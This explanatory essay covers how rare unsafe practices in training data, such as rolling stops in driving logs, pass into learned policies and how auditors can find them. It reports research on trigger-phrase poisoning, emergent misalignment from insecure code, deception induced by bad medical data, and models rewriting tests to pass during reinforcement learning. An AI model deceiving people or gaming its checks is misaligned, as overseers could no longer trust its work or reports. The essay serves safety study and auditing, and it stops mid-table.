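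A minority habit can also become the majority by chance in a small sample. Suppose 40% of drivers would make a rolling stop at some junction, but the log contains only three clips of it. There is a 35% chance that rolling stops outnumber full stops in those clips, and sharpening would then favour the rolling stop. Feldman's theory covers classification, and the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

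A model's limited capacity can prevent it from learning rare material. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts language models could recall. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. More training barely helped below the share at which recall jumped. A 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing at a 20% share after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

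Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for space. A model of limited size lowers its loss most by learning whatever gives the largest improvement per unit of capacity, and below some frequency a fact isn't worth storing. Their theory predicts that the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size $M$, and their experiments with biographies of varying frequency gave approximately

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto M^{-1.15}$$

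At that rate, a model ten times larger would learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer. A developer could therefore find no trace of a hazard in a small trial model and still see it appear in the full-sized one.

An experiment with planted documents, however, suggests that their share of the training data doesn't matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught language models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This took about the same number of planted documents whatever the size of the model and its training data. Models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned the behaviour from 250 documents, but not from 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for it 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

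The two findings probably differ because the models had to learn different things. Gu and colleagues' main experiments used hundreds of thousands of biographies, each with its own facts to store. Souly and colleagues' documents were all examples of one simple rule, which takes up little capacity however much other text surrounds it. A widespread driving habit is also one rule with many examples, so a policy may learn it despite a low overall rate if the log contains enough of those examples.

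The figure of 250 doesn't apply to driving logs, though. Gibberish followed the planted phrase in every planted document, so the within-situation rate was 100%. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model would repeat a practice that people follow 10% or 60% of the time. The phrase was also identical each time. In driving logs, a hedge may block the view at one junction and a parked van at another. These are much harder to recognise as the same situation, so a policy may need many more examples.

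## Can training make the practice spread or do more harm than it did among people?

How much harm a practice does depends on three quantities:

harms = encounters with the situation × rate of the practice × chance of harm each time

Lowering the temperature changes only how often the policy rolls through hidden junctions. A policy that does this no more often than people do could still hurt more people if each roll is riskier. It could also roll through junctions where people stop. And a policy that runs in thousands of cars goes through far more junctions than any one driver.

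### Checks that the log doesn't show

A driver who rolls through a hidden junction has usually checked for traffic somehow, perhaps by seeing movement through a gap in the hedge, hearing an engine, or noticing headlights on a wet road. The clip shows the car rolling through but may not show that the driver checked.

Suppose a cyclist is crossing on 1% of approaches, and drivers who were about to roll notice 99% of these cyclists and stop, but hit the rest. The drivers then hit about one cyclist per 10,000 rolls. If the policy's camera can't pick up the cues the drivers used, clips with and without a cyclist look alike, so the policy learns to roll in both cases. It then hits a cyclist on about one roll in 100, which is 100 times the drivers' rate, even though it rolls almost exactly as often as they did. Late braking would prevent some of these collisions.

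A policy can also follow the wrong cue when the right one is available, which researchers call causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy can predict braking very well from the light. When the policy is driving, though, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the pedestrian, or any other road hazard, as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

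De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games by letting some policies see the demonstrator's previous action. The policies predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never matched them. De Haan and colleagues also report another group's results from a realistic driving simulator. A policy that could see the car's past path predicted drivers' actions better than one that couldn't, but its collision figure was higher, at 6.49 compared with 3.38, with wide margins of error on both.

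*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common version of this problem, in which the policy mostly repeats its previous action. During a rolling stop, a driver nearly always does what they were doing a tenth of a second earlier. The few frames in which a driver sees someone and brakes add very little to the total loss, so a policy could learn to keep rolling without learning when to brake.

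More recent robot policies still follow the wrong cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on over a million robot recordings from many separate projects. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers also trained a policy on a real robot, using demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the policy carried out the first.

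Xing and colleagues trace the problem to collections made of separate, uniform parts. For two parts with no viewpoints or tasks in common, they measure how strongly the viewpoint predicts the task as

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of viewpoints and of tasks within each part, measured in bits. With no variety, $\bar I$ is 1 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With eight equally likely viewpoints and eight equally likely tasks in each part, $C$ is 12 and $\bar I$ falls to 0.25.

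A latent hazard could spread if the policy learns the wrong cue for when to stop. Suppose a developer records hidden junctions mainly in one town, where drivers roll through without stopping, and busy junctions mainly in another, where drivers stop. The policy may learn to decide whether to stop from how the town looks, and then roll through a busy junction in the first town.

Asking a policy to explain its actions may not reveal such a mistake. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a driving benchmark in which models' accuracy on questions about causes was unrelated to their accuracy in predicting the car's path. Recording where the driver looked may help more, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training for this purpose, but gaze data can't supply a cue that the camera missed.

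These experiments show policies following wrong cues, so they are only indirect evidence about policies that lack a cue people had. A machine can also have advantages over a person, since a roof sensor may have a view over the hedge and software may brake sooner.

### Small errors and narrow margins

A policy's small errors can compound as they move it away from the states in the demonstration data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists limited model capacity, noisy sensors and delayed controls among the sources of these errors.

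Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. If the policy departs from the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits, and each of $H$ steps is worth at most one point, then up to a constant factor

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim H^2\epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's expected score and $J(\hat\pi)$ is the policy's. The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of $H$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, mistakes that affect only their own step would spoil 0.1 steps per run on average. If every mistake also spoils the rest of the run, the average is about 5 steps.

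Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can often avoid this growth if it minimises the log loss $L(\theta)$, which is the loss used to train on action probabilities. They analyse the policy's behaviour over whole runs instead of averaging its errors over single steps. Under their conditions, the loss in score grows only in proportion to $H$, and it doesn't grow at all if the total score for a run has a fixed limit.

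The conditions are demanding. Some setting of the policy's parameters must match the expert exactly, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, and the expert must always act the same way in the same state. A group of drivers who roll 60% of the time and stop 40% of the time fails the last condition. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's actions in a given state vary, although log loss still achieves linear growth if mistakes are easy to recover from.

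Imitation errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which the error of a smooth policy that outputs a single action grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the expert is smooth and consistent, and disturbances die away without intervention. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and a correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. In their simulation, applying no control eventually kept the system closer to its target than any learned policy did.

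These are worst cases. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions did not get worse relative to the expert over longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that policies can avoid their worst case by committing to several actions at once or by generating varied actions with a diffusion model. Behaviour cloning can succeed without these changes if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when disturbances grow by themselves, no method using only the expert's recordings can avoid exponential error in general.

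Drift matters most when people leave a narrow margin, because a margin that is wide enough for them can be too narrow for the policy. As an illustration, suppose skilled drivers pass cyclists with an average gap of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a driver touches a cyclist about once in 3.5 million passes. A policy that copies these gaps and adds drift with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres makes contact about once in 360 passes. If the drivers had left an average of 1.5 metres, the same drift would cause contact about once in 63,000 passes.

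Removing demonstrations that contain mistakes could make it more dangerous when a policy drifts off course. *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies* (2026) explains that a policy trained without missteps may be unable to recover from one. A developer who deletes every clip in which a driver strays too close to a cyclist also deletes the examples of drivers correcting that mistake.

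### From insecure code to bad advice

Training a model on one bad practice can affect its behaviour in unrelated situations. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

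The original experiment had two controls. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the insecure code alone didn't explain the effect. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did misbehave when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, so the second control hadn't fully removed the effect.

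A model wrote every answer in the insecure dataset, and all of them were bad, whereas latent hazards are rare and come from people. Studies that varied the share of bad examples are therefore more informative. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) replaced some of the bad examples with good ones while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code was insecure or at least 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong.

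Dubiński and colleagues found that such tests can miss the problem. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the same general questions in two ways. One way used a system prompt that told the model to put its answer in a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
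| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The percentages are the shares of answers that were misaligned. Some misalignment remained in the Python format even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. In another experiment, the training data combined poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when told that somebody felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. So diluting bad data with good data mostly confined the misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the bad data.

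Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed synthetic bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data at shares as low as 1% and measured whether models stated facts honestly under pressure. At 1%, the honesty score fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama 3.1 8B. On a separate test, Llama's deception did not clearly increase until the bad share reached 30%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty in four models at very low shares of bad medical advice.

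The evidence from natural human mistakes is more reassuring. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written in real projects, as well as on naturally incorrect maths answers. After they excluded incoherent models, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. An internal feature that they link to a "toxic persona" became active after training on synthetic bad data but stayed mostly inactive after training on human data. They don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a latent hazard in code.

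One likely reason for the difference is how deliberate the bad behaviour looks. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists apparent intent and the share of bad examples among the drivers of the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also found much more misalignment from training examples written as requests for advice than from code completions with the same meaning. A careless database query in a long coding trace shows little sign of intent, makes up a small share of the data, and is code rather than a request for advice.

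Low rates are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic or scatological preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, by a common scoring method. It compares these rates with 4.0% in another group's experiment with insecure code.

A policy may keep the original practice even when it shows no broad misalignment. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) combined the weights of misaligned models with weights from harmless training. The broad misbehaviour faded first, while more of the narrow bad advice survived. A policy that outputs only steering and speed can't give medical advice, so for driving the main concern is still the practice itself and its possible spread to similar situations.

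### When training rewards the shortcut

Developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which favours whatever earns the most reward. If a rolling stop saves two seconds and leads to harm once in 10,000 times, it earns more reward than a full stop unless the penalty for harm outweighs 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours) of delay. Even a large enough penalty may have no effect in a short training run, because a policy that makes 1,000 rolling stops has about a 90% chance of causing no harm and so never incurring the penalty.

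Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Countdown-Code* how a rare shortcut can become dominant. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve about 16,000 arithmetic puzzles by editing a program. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, for example by changing the test so that it always passed. They kept the 15,599 traces that passed. About 1.2% of these were cheats that nobody had planted.

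They then trained smaller models on these traces and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. After imitation alone, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90%. When the researchers removed the cheating traces from Qwen2.5-7B's data and repeated the training, it hardly ever cheated. A few examples had therefore been enough to make the shortcut available, and reinforcement learning then made it common.

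The overall rate of 1.2% understates how common cheating was in the situation where it occurred. If the round figure of 16,000 is accurate, the teacher failed or cheated on roughly 590 puzzles, and about a third of those were cheating.

The models varied a lot. Llama 3.1 8B never started cheating, while two of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning began to cheat without seeing any examples. In a separate test on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues held the dataset at 2,000 traces and varied the share that were cheats. Models trained with 5% cheats took longer to start cheating than those trained with 10% or 20%, and for two of the three, the rate of cheating also levelled off lower.

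Cheating also spread beyond the puzzles to a standard set of coding problems, where the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. Models cheated on these problems by writing the expected answers directly into the code, whereas on the puzzles the model had rewritten the test.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly high rates in another setting, where 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats during reinforcement learning with no penalty for cheating. Both studies used small models that had an easy way to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested more capable coding agents and found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, and less cheating by Anthropic's stronger reasoning models than by its weaker ones. It cautions that the stronger models may cheat on harder tasks instead.

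These results apply to driving only by analogy, but they are better evidence about latent hazards than most because the cheats arose naturally. They also show that a low rate of cheating after imitation doesn't guarantee a low rate after the next stage of training.

### One policy in a million encounters

When a developer installs the same policy across a fleet, even a small change in the rate or the risk adds up. The table shows the expected harms per million encounters with hidden junctions. The policy runs at a temperature of 0.5, which raises the rolling rate from 60% to 69%.

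| Who is driving | Rolls | Harm per roll | Harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 60 |
| Policy, same risk per roll | 69% | 1 in 10,000 | 69 |
| Policy that halves the risk | 69% | 1 in 20,000 | 35 |
| Policy that doubles the risk | 69% | 1 in 5,000 | 138 |

Sharpening adds nine harms, but halving or doubling the risk per roll changes the total far more. An audit that measures only how often the policy rolls would miss the risk per roll, which matters more.

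The harms may also come in clusters, because every car in the fleet runs the same policy, while human drivers look in different places and react at different speeds. If a council opens a cycle lane behind the hedge, some drivers will adapt within days, but the whole fleet will keep making the same mistake until the developer changes the policy.

On the other hand, a fleet is easier to correct than millions of drivers, because one update can change every car, as with Tesla's rolling stops. A fleet also gathers evidence much faster than a person. A driver who meets two hidden junctions a day and rolls through 60% of them would cause harm about once every 23 years on average, which is too seldom to learn from. A fleet that meets 10,000 such junctions a day and rolls through them at the 69% rate would cause harm about once every day and a half.

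That advantage depends on the developer connecting the crashes to the practice and finding a fix that works. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars within two weeks, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Updates can also introduce faults across a fleet, and Waymo traced the behaviour that led to the recall to one of its own software releases.

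## How many records must an auditor examine to find a rare hazard?

To catch the rolling stop before training, an auditor has to find it among a million clips. Watching them all, at a minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so the auditor has to work from a sample. The rarer the practice, the larger the sample has to be.

Suppose the practice appears in a share $p$ of the records and the auditor picks $n$ of them at random. Each record has a $1-p$ chance of not showing the practice, so the chance that all $n$ miss it is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one case is

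$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a hazard that occurs in a fraction $p$ of clips, an auditor must watch $n \ge \ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ randomly chosen clips. Rolling stops at hidden junctions occur in 0.12% of clips overall, so the auditor would need to watch 2,495 clips, which would take about 42 hours.

When $p$ is small, this is close to $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. Conversely, an auditor who finds no hazards in $n$ records can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three and usually cite a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report lists no complications. A surgeon who has removed 300 gallbladders without a bile duct injury can rule out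 only injury rates above 1%, which is twice the typical rate.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI systems. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a language model with no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still have a true rate of up to 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would give none in such a test 59% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies an exact version of the rule to trained policies: about 45 runs without a failure show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

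The figure $3/n$ is an upper bound, so it misleads people who treat it as an estimate. Drug regulators use it to assign frequencies to some side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make those side effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the zero count with whatever else is known. For example, 500 clean clips shouldn't reassure an auditor who knows that many drivers roll through stop signs, since 500 clips from a dataset with our 0.12% rate would all be clean 55% of the time.

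### Starting from the situation

The sample can be far smaller if the auditor draws it from the right situation.

| Clips the auditor draws from | Share with a rolling stop at a hidden junction | Clips needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All clips | 0.12% | 2,495 |
| Any stop sign | 3% | 99 |
| Hidden junctions | 60% | 4 |

The saving depends on finding the hidden junctions without watching clips at random. They make up 0.2% of the clips, so an auditor would have to watch about 2,000 random clips to find four, which is hardly quicker than looking for the rolling stop directly. Searching the log by map position could list them in minutes, so defining the situation and searching for it helps the audit more than reading more clips.

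Four clips are enough to discover a common habit but not to rule one out. If all four drivers stopped fully, the true rate of rolling stops could still be as high as 53%. Rarer habits take more clips to find. If 0.7% of drivers who meet a stopped school bus pass it illegally, the auditor needs about 430 such encounters, or a day's work, for a 95% chance of seeing one pass. If only one clip in 1,000 shows such an encounter, the auditor would have to review about 430,000 randomly chosen clips to see that many.

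An auditor who looks only where a hazard seems likely will miss hazards elsewhere. Stratified review divides the records into groups, samples some more heavily, and weights each group's result by its share of the data. Suppose hidden junctions make up 0.2% of the clips. The auditor watches 300 of these and finds 180 rolling stops, then watches 3,000 other clips and finds nothing unsafe. The estimated overall rate of unsafe clips is 0.2% × 60%, or 0.12%. But by the rule of three, the rate in the other clips could be as high as 0.1%, so they could contain nearly as many unsafe clips as the hidden junctions do.

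Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) suggest the same approach for language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replay real conversations through an unreleased OpenAI model, and note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. Oversampling conversations where failure is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling, could help.

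### A thousand clips from one driver

These formulas assume that the records are independent, and driving clips usually aren't. Suppose 60% of drivers always roll through hidden junctions and 40% always stop. Four clips from four drivers have a 97% chance of including a roll, but four clips from one driver have only a 60% chance.

The standard correction divides the number of records by the design effect,

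$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the average number of records per driver and $\rho$ measures how alike one driver's records are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. Kaur gives the example of 25 prompts written from each template with $\rho = 0.1$, where the design effect is 3.4 and 1,000 prompts are worth about 290. Habits can make driving clips much more alike than that. If 2,500 clips come from 50 drivers and $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5 and the clips are worth about 98 independent ones. At the extreme, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, each group of perfectly correlated records counts as a single observation. A thousand clips from one driver would then be worth one.

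Real driving data show some clustering of this kind. *Crashing Left vs. Right* analysed SHRP 2, a large American study of everyday driving, and counted 3,737 crashes and near crashes among 3,545 participants. If these had been spread at random, about 65% of participants would have had at least one, but only 49% did. Part of the difference is presumably because some people drove more than others. A habit that causes no near misses may cluster more or less strongly than these events.

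Kaur warns that putting the reduced sample size into the earlier formulas gives only a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary between drivers, is better. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also favours this kind of model for small clustered samples.

It is better to watch a few clips from many drivers than many clips from a few. If each driver's habits are fixed, up to 14% of drivers could still have the unsafe habit after an auditor finds 1,000 clean clips from 20 drivers. Sampling many people isn't possible with every dataset. In the pig gallbladder recordings described earlier, one person made about 94% of the 18,000 demonstrations.

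### What a detector's flags are worth

Software can search every clip, but the rarer the hazard, the larger the share of its flags that are false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unsafe clips (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones (its false-positive rate). Out of a million clips, it would flag 1,140 of the 1,200 unsafe ones and 9,988 of the 998,800 safe ones. About one in ten of its 11,128 flags would be correct.

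A further check by a slower program can reduce the number of flagged records that a person has to watch. In the table, this program keeps 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Clips remaining | Unsafe clips among them | Share unsafe | Time to watch them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dataset | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.12% | 16,667 hours |
| After the detector | 11,128 | 1,140 | 10% | 185 hours |
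| After the second check | 1,525 | 1,026 | 67% | 25 hours |

The second check saves 160 hours of watching but misses another 114 unsafe clips. It would save less time if both programs made the same mistakes, for example by measuring speed wrongly whenever the tracking is poor.

The SHRP 2 researchers used a two-stage search of this kind on real driving. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, they ran a dozen trigger programs on 5,512,900 trip files and then checked the results by hand, which left 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near crashes. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (2015) describes the video checking as slow, expensive and possibly error-prone. These events occurred naturally, at a rate of about one per 1,300 trips. But the most accurate trigger detected hard braking, which a gentle rolling stop doesn't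 involve.

Narrowing the search to the right situation helps here too. If the detector works equally well on the 2,000 clips of hidden junctions, it produces 1,140 true flags and only 8 false ones. It may do worse, though, because a slow full stop at a hidden junction looks more like a rolling stop than ordinary driving does.

### Checking what the detector didn't flag

In this example the detector leaves 60 unsafe clips among the 988,872 it doesn't flag. The auditor can't learn the number of missed clips from the flags, because a detector that missed half the unsafe clips would also produce a list of flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in an AI agent's work. It concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

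Sampling the unflagged clips at random is a weak test. If the auditor watches 3,000 and finds nothing, the rule of three still allows for up to about 990 unsafe clips among the rest, in which case the detector caught only 54% of the unsafe clips. Sampling unflagged clips of hidden junctions works better. There are 852 of these, including the 60 unsafe clips that the detector missed, so watching 300 should turn up about 21 of the 60. The auditor still needs a separate random sample of the other unflagged clips, in case the practice also occurs somewhere unexpected.

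Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, require for their statistical guarantee that every true failure have some chance of a trusted check, even if the automated judge passed it. Otherwise, the judge could miss the same kind of failure indefinitely. In their experiment on coding-agent sessions, checking a random share of the judge's labels reduced the number of trusted labels from 3,045 to 896 on average, but it required evaluating 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

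### Correcting a rate for the reviewers' errors

If the auditor only needs to know how common a practice is, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the flag rate for known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade other models' answers. It estimates the true rate as

$$\hat\pi=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

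where $r$ is the share of records flagged, $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-positive rate. In the running example, (1.1128% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) gives 0.12%, as it should.

For rare hazards, the formula's estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate $f$. If the auditor believed $f$ was 0.9%, the estimate would be 0.23%, and at 1.1% it would be 0.01%. Measuring $f$ to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 40,000 safe clips, so it is less work to watch all 11,128 flagged ones. If the flag rate falls below $f$, the formula gives a negative number, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero.

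The correction works much better for common practices. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-on instructions for AI agents. A check of 200 of them changed its estimate of the share with flaws only from 26.1% to 26.5%. Our detector would flag 57.4% of clips within hidden junctions, and the corrected rate would stay close to 60% whether the false-positive rate was 1% or 2%.

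The formula can also correct for human raters' errors. Residents passed 45% of the Dutch gallbladder videos described earlier, and surgeons passed 53%. If residents alone scored a similar new batch and again passed 45%, the formula would correct this to 53%. But it would more than double any sampling error in the 45%, because the residents' scores separate good views from poor ones only moderately well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability with weak automated judges. The formula also can't identify which videos the residents misjudged.

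### Hazards nobody has named

When auditors don't know which hazards to look for, the kinds they have already found give some idea of how many records contain new ones. Suppose reviewers watch 5,000 clips, sort the unsafe practices into kinds, and find 12 kinds that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that 12 ÷ 5,000, or 0.24%, of all records show a kind the reviewers haven't seen. In a million clips that is about 2,400, twice the number of rolling stops at hidden junctions.

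We can see why by imagining that an auditor shuffles the 5,000 clips and watches them again. The last clip shows a new kind of hazard only if that kind appears nowhere else in the sample. Twelve clips meet this condition, so the chance is 12 in 5,000, and it is almost the same for the next clip from the log. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by Good, which reported work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking.

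The estimate is rough, because chance variation in a count of 12 means the share could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 0.4%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much looser general guarantee, which for 5,000 records puts the estimate only within about 7 percentage points of the truth. The result also depends on how finely the reviewers divide hazards into kinds. If they count a hedge and a parked van as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once.

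Auditors may also stop as soon as the estimate looks low, which favours lucky samples. Li, Hays and colleagues avoid this with an imaginary bet that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit, such as 10%. With a moderate stake, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the balance by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is still above 10%, the bet tends to lose money and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. An auditor can therefore check the balance after every session and stop once it reaches that level. The full method combines many such bets with different stakes and starting points.

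They tested it on about 5,000 real coding sessions, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Reaching the 10% limit took about 3,045 sessions on average. These failures arose naturally, but they were much more common than most latent hazards. A 10% limit would be far too loose for those hazards.

Williams and colleagues set a much lower limit by using more data. They sampled about 700,000 items, aiming to rule out any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in more than 0.00286% of ChatGPT traffic, and found no new kinds. The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004%, but only for a single kind that reviewers would recognise from one example. Williams and colleagues allowed for ten new kinds and assumed that their audit would detect a kind only once it appeared ten times, which raised the limit nearly sevenfold. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting every kind that appears ten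 times, but a practice that looks normal could appear thousands of times without anyone marking it as unsafe.

### Comparing two auditors

Having two people search the same clips separately gives some evidence about what they overlooked. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's 40, which suggests that this auditor finds about half of all hazards. If 30 is half, the total is about 60:

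$$\hat N=\frac{40\times 30}{20}=60$$

Together they found 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by tagging some animals and seeing how many tagged ones they catch again. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that others have used it to estimate the number of faults in software. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a dataset, comparing solar panels detected in images with an official register of them. The auditors have to record which clips they flagged, because their totals alone don't show the overlap.

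The formula assumes that one auditor's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Usually, though, some hazards are easier for everyone to see. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each auditor finds 70% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones. Each finds 40, they share about 25, and the formula gives 64 instead of 100. If both auditors consider rolling stops normal, neither lists those clips, so they add nothing to the estimate.

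False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If each auditor in the first example also wrongly flagged 10 clips that the other did not, the formula would give 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100 instead of 60. A second person should therefore confirm the flags before anyone estimates the total.

Two drivers from the same town would make a poor pair of auditors because they probably roll through the same junctions. It would be better to pair one driver with a program that measures whether the wheels stopped. If the program flags hundreds of clips that the driver passed as safe, and a closer look confirms the rolling stops, those clips reveal a blind spot that two drivers would have shared.

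## What can written rules, code analysers and physical models detect?

A program can detect that a car's wheels never stopped only after somebody defines a stop, says where it must happen and lists the exceptions. That takes work, but the program can then check all one million clips, so it doesn't matter much how rare the practice is.

### Turning a traffic law into a check

Esterle and colleagues start by splitting a law into a premise, which covers when it applies, and a conclusion, which covers what the driver must then do. They add any exceptions to the premise. For a stop sign, the premise is that the front of the car crosses the stop line, and the conclusion is that the car stopped just before. In signal temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on measurements over time, this becomes

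$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{cross}\rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}(v\le 0.2)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and $v$ is the speed in metres per second. Whenever the car crosses a stop line, it must have slowed to 0.2 m/s or less within the previous three seconds.

As *ScenicRules* (2026) explains, the logic can also measure how badly a record violates a rule, using a number called the satisfaction margin, or robustness. For $v \le 0.2$, the margin at each moment is $0.2 - v$. The operator $\mathbf{O}$ takes the highest margin in its window, because one stop satisfies it, and $\mathbf{G}$ takes the lowest margin over all crossings, because one violation breaks the rule. The table shows this calculation for two invented drivers.

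| Seconds before the line | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver A, speed | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | |
| Driver A, margin | −5.8 | −4.3 | −3.8 | −4.0 | −3.8 (violation) |
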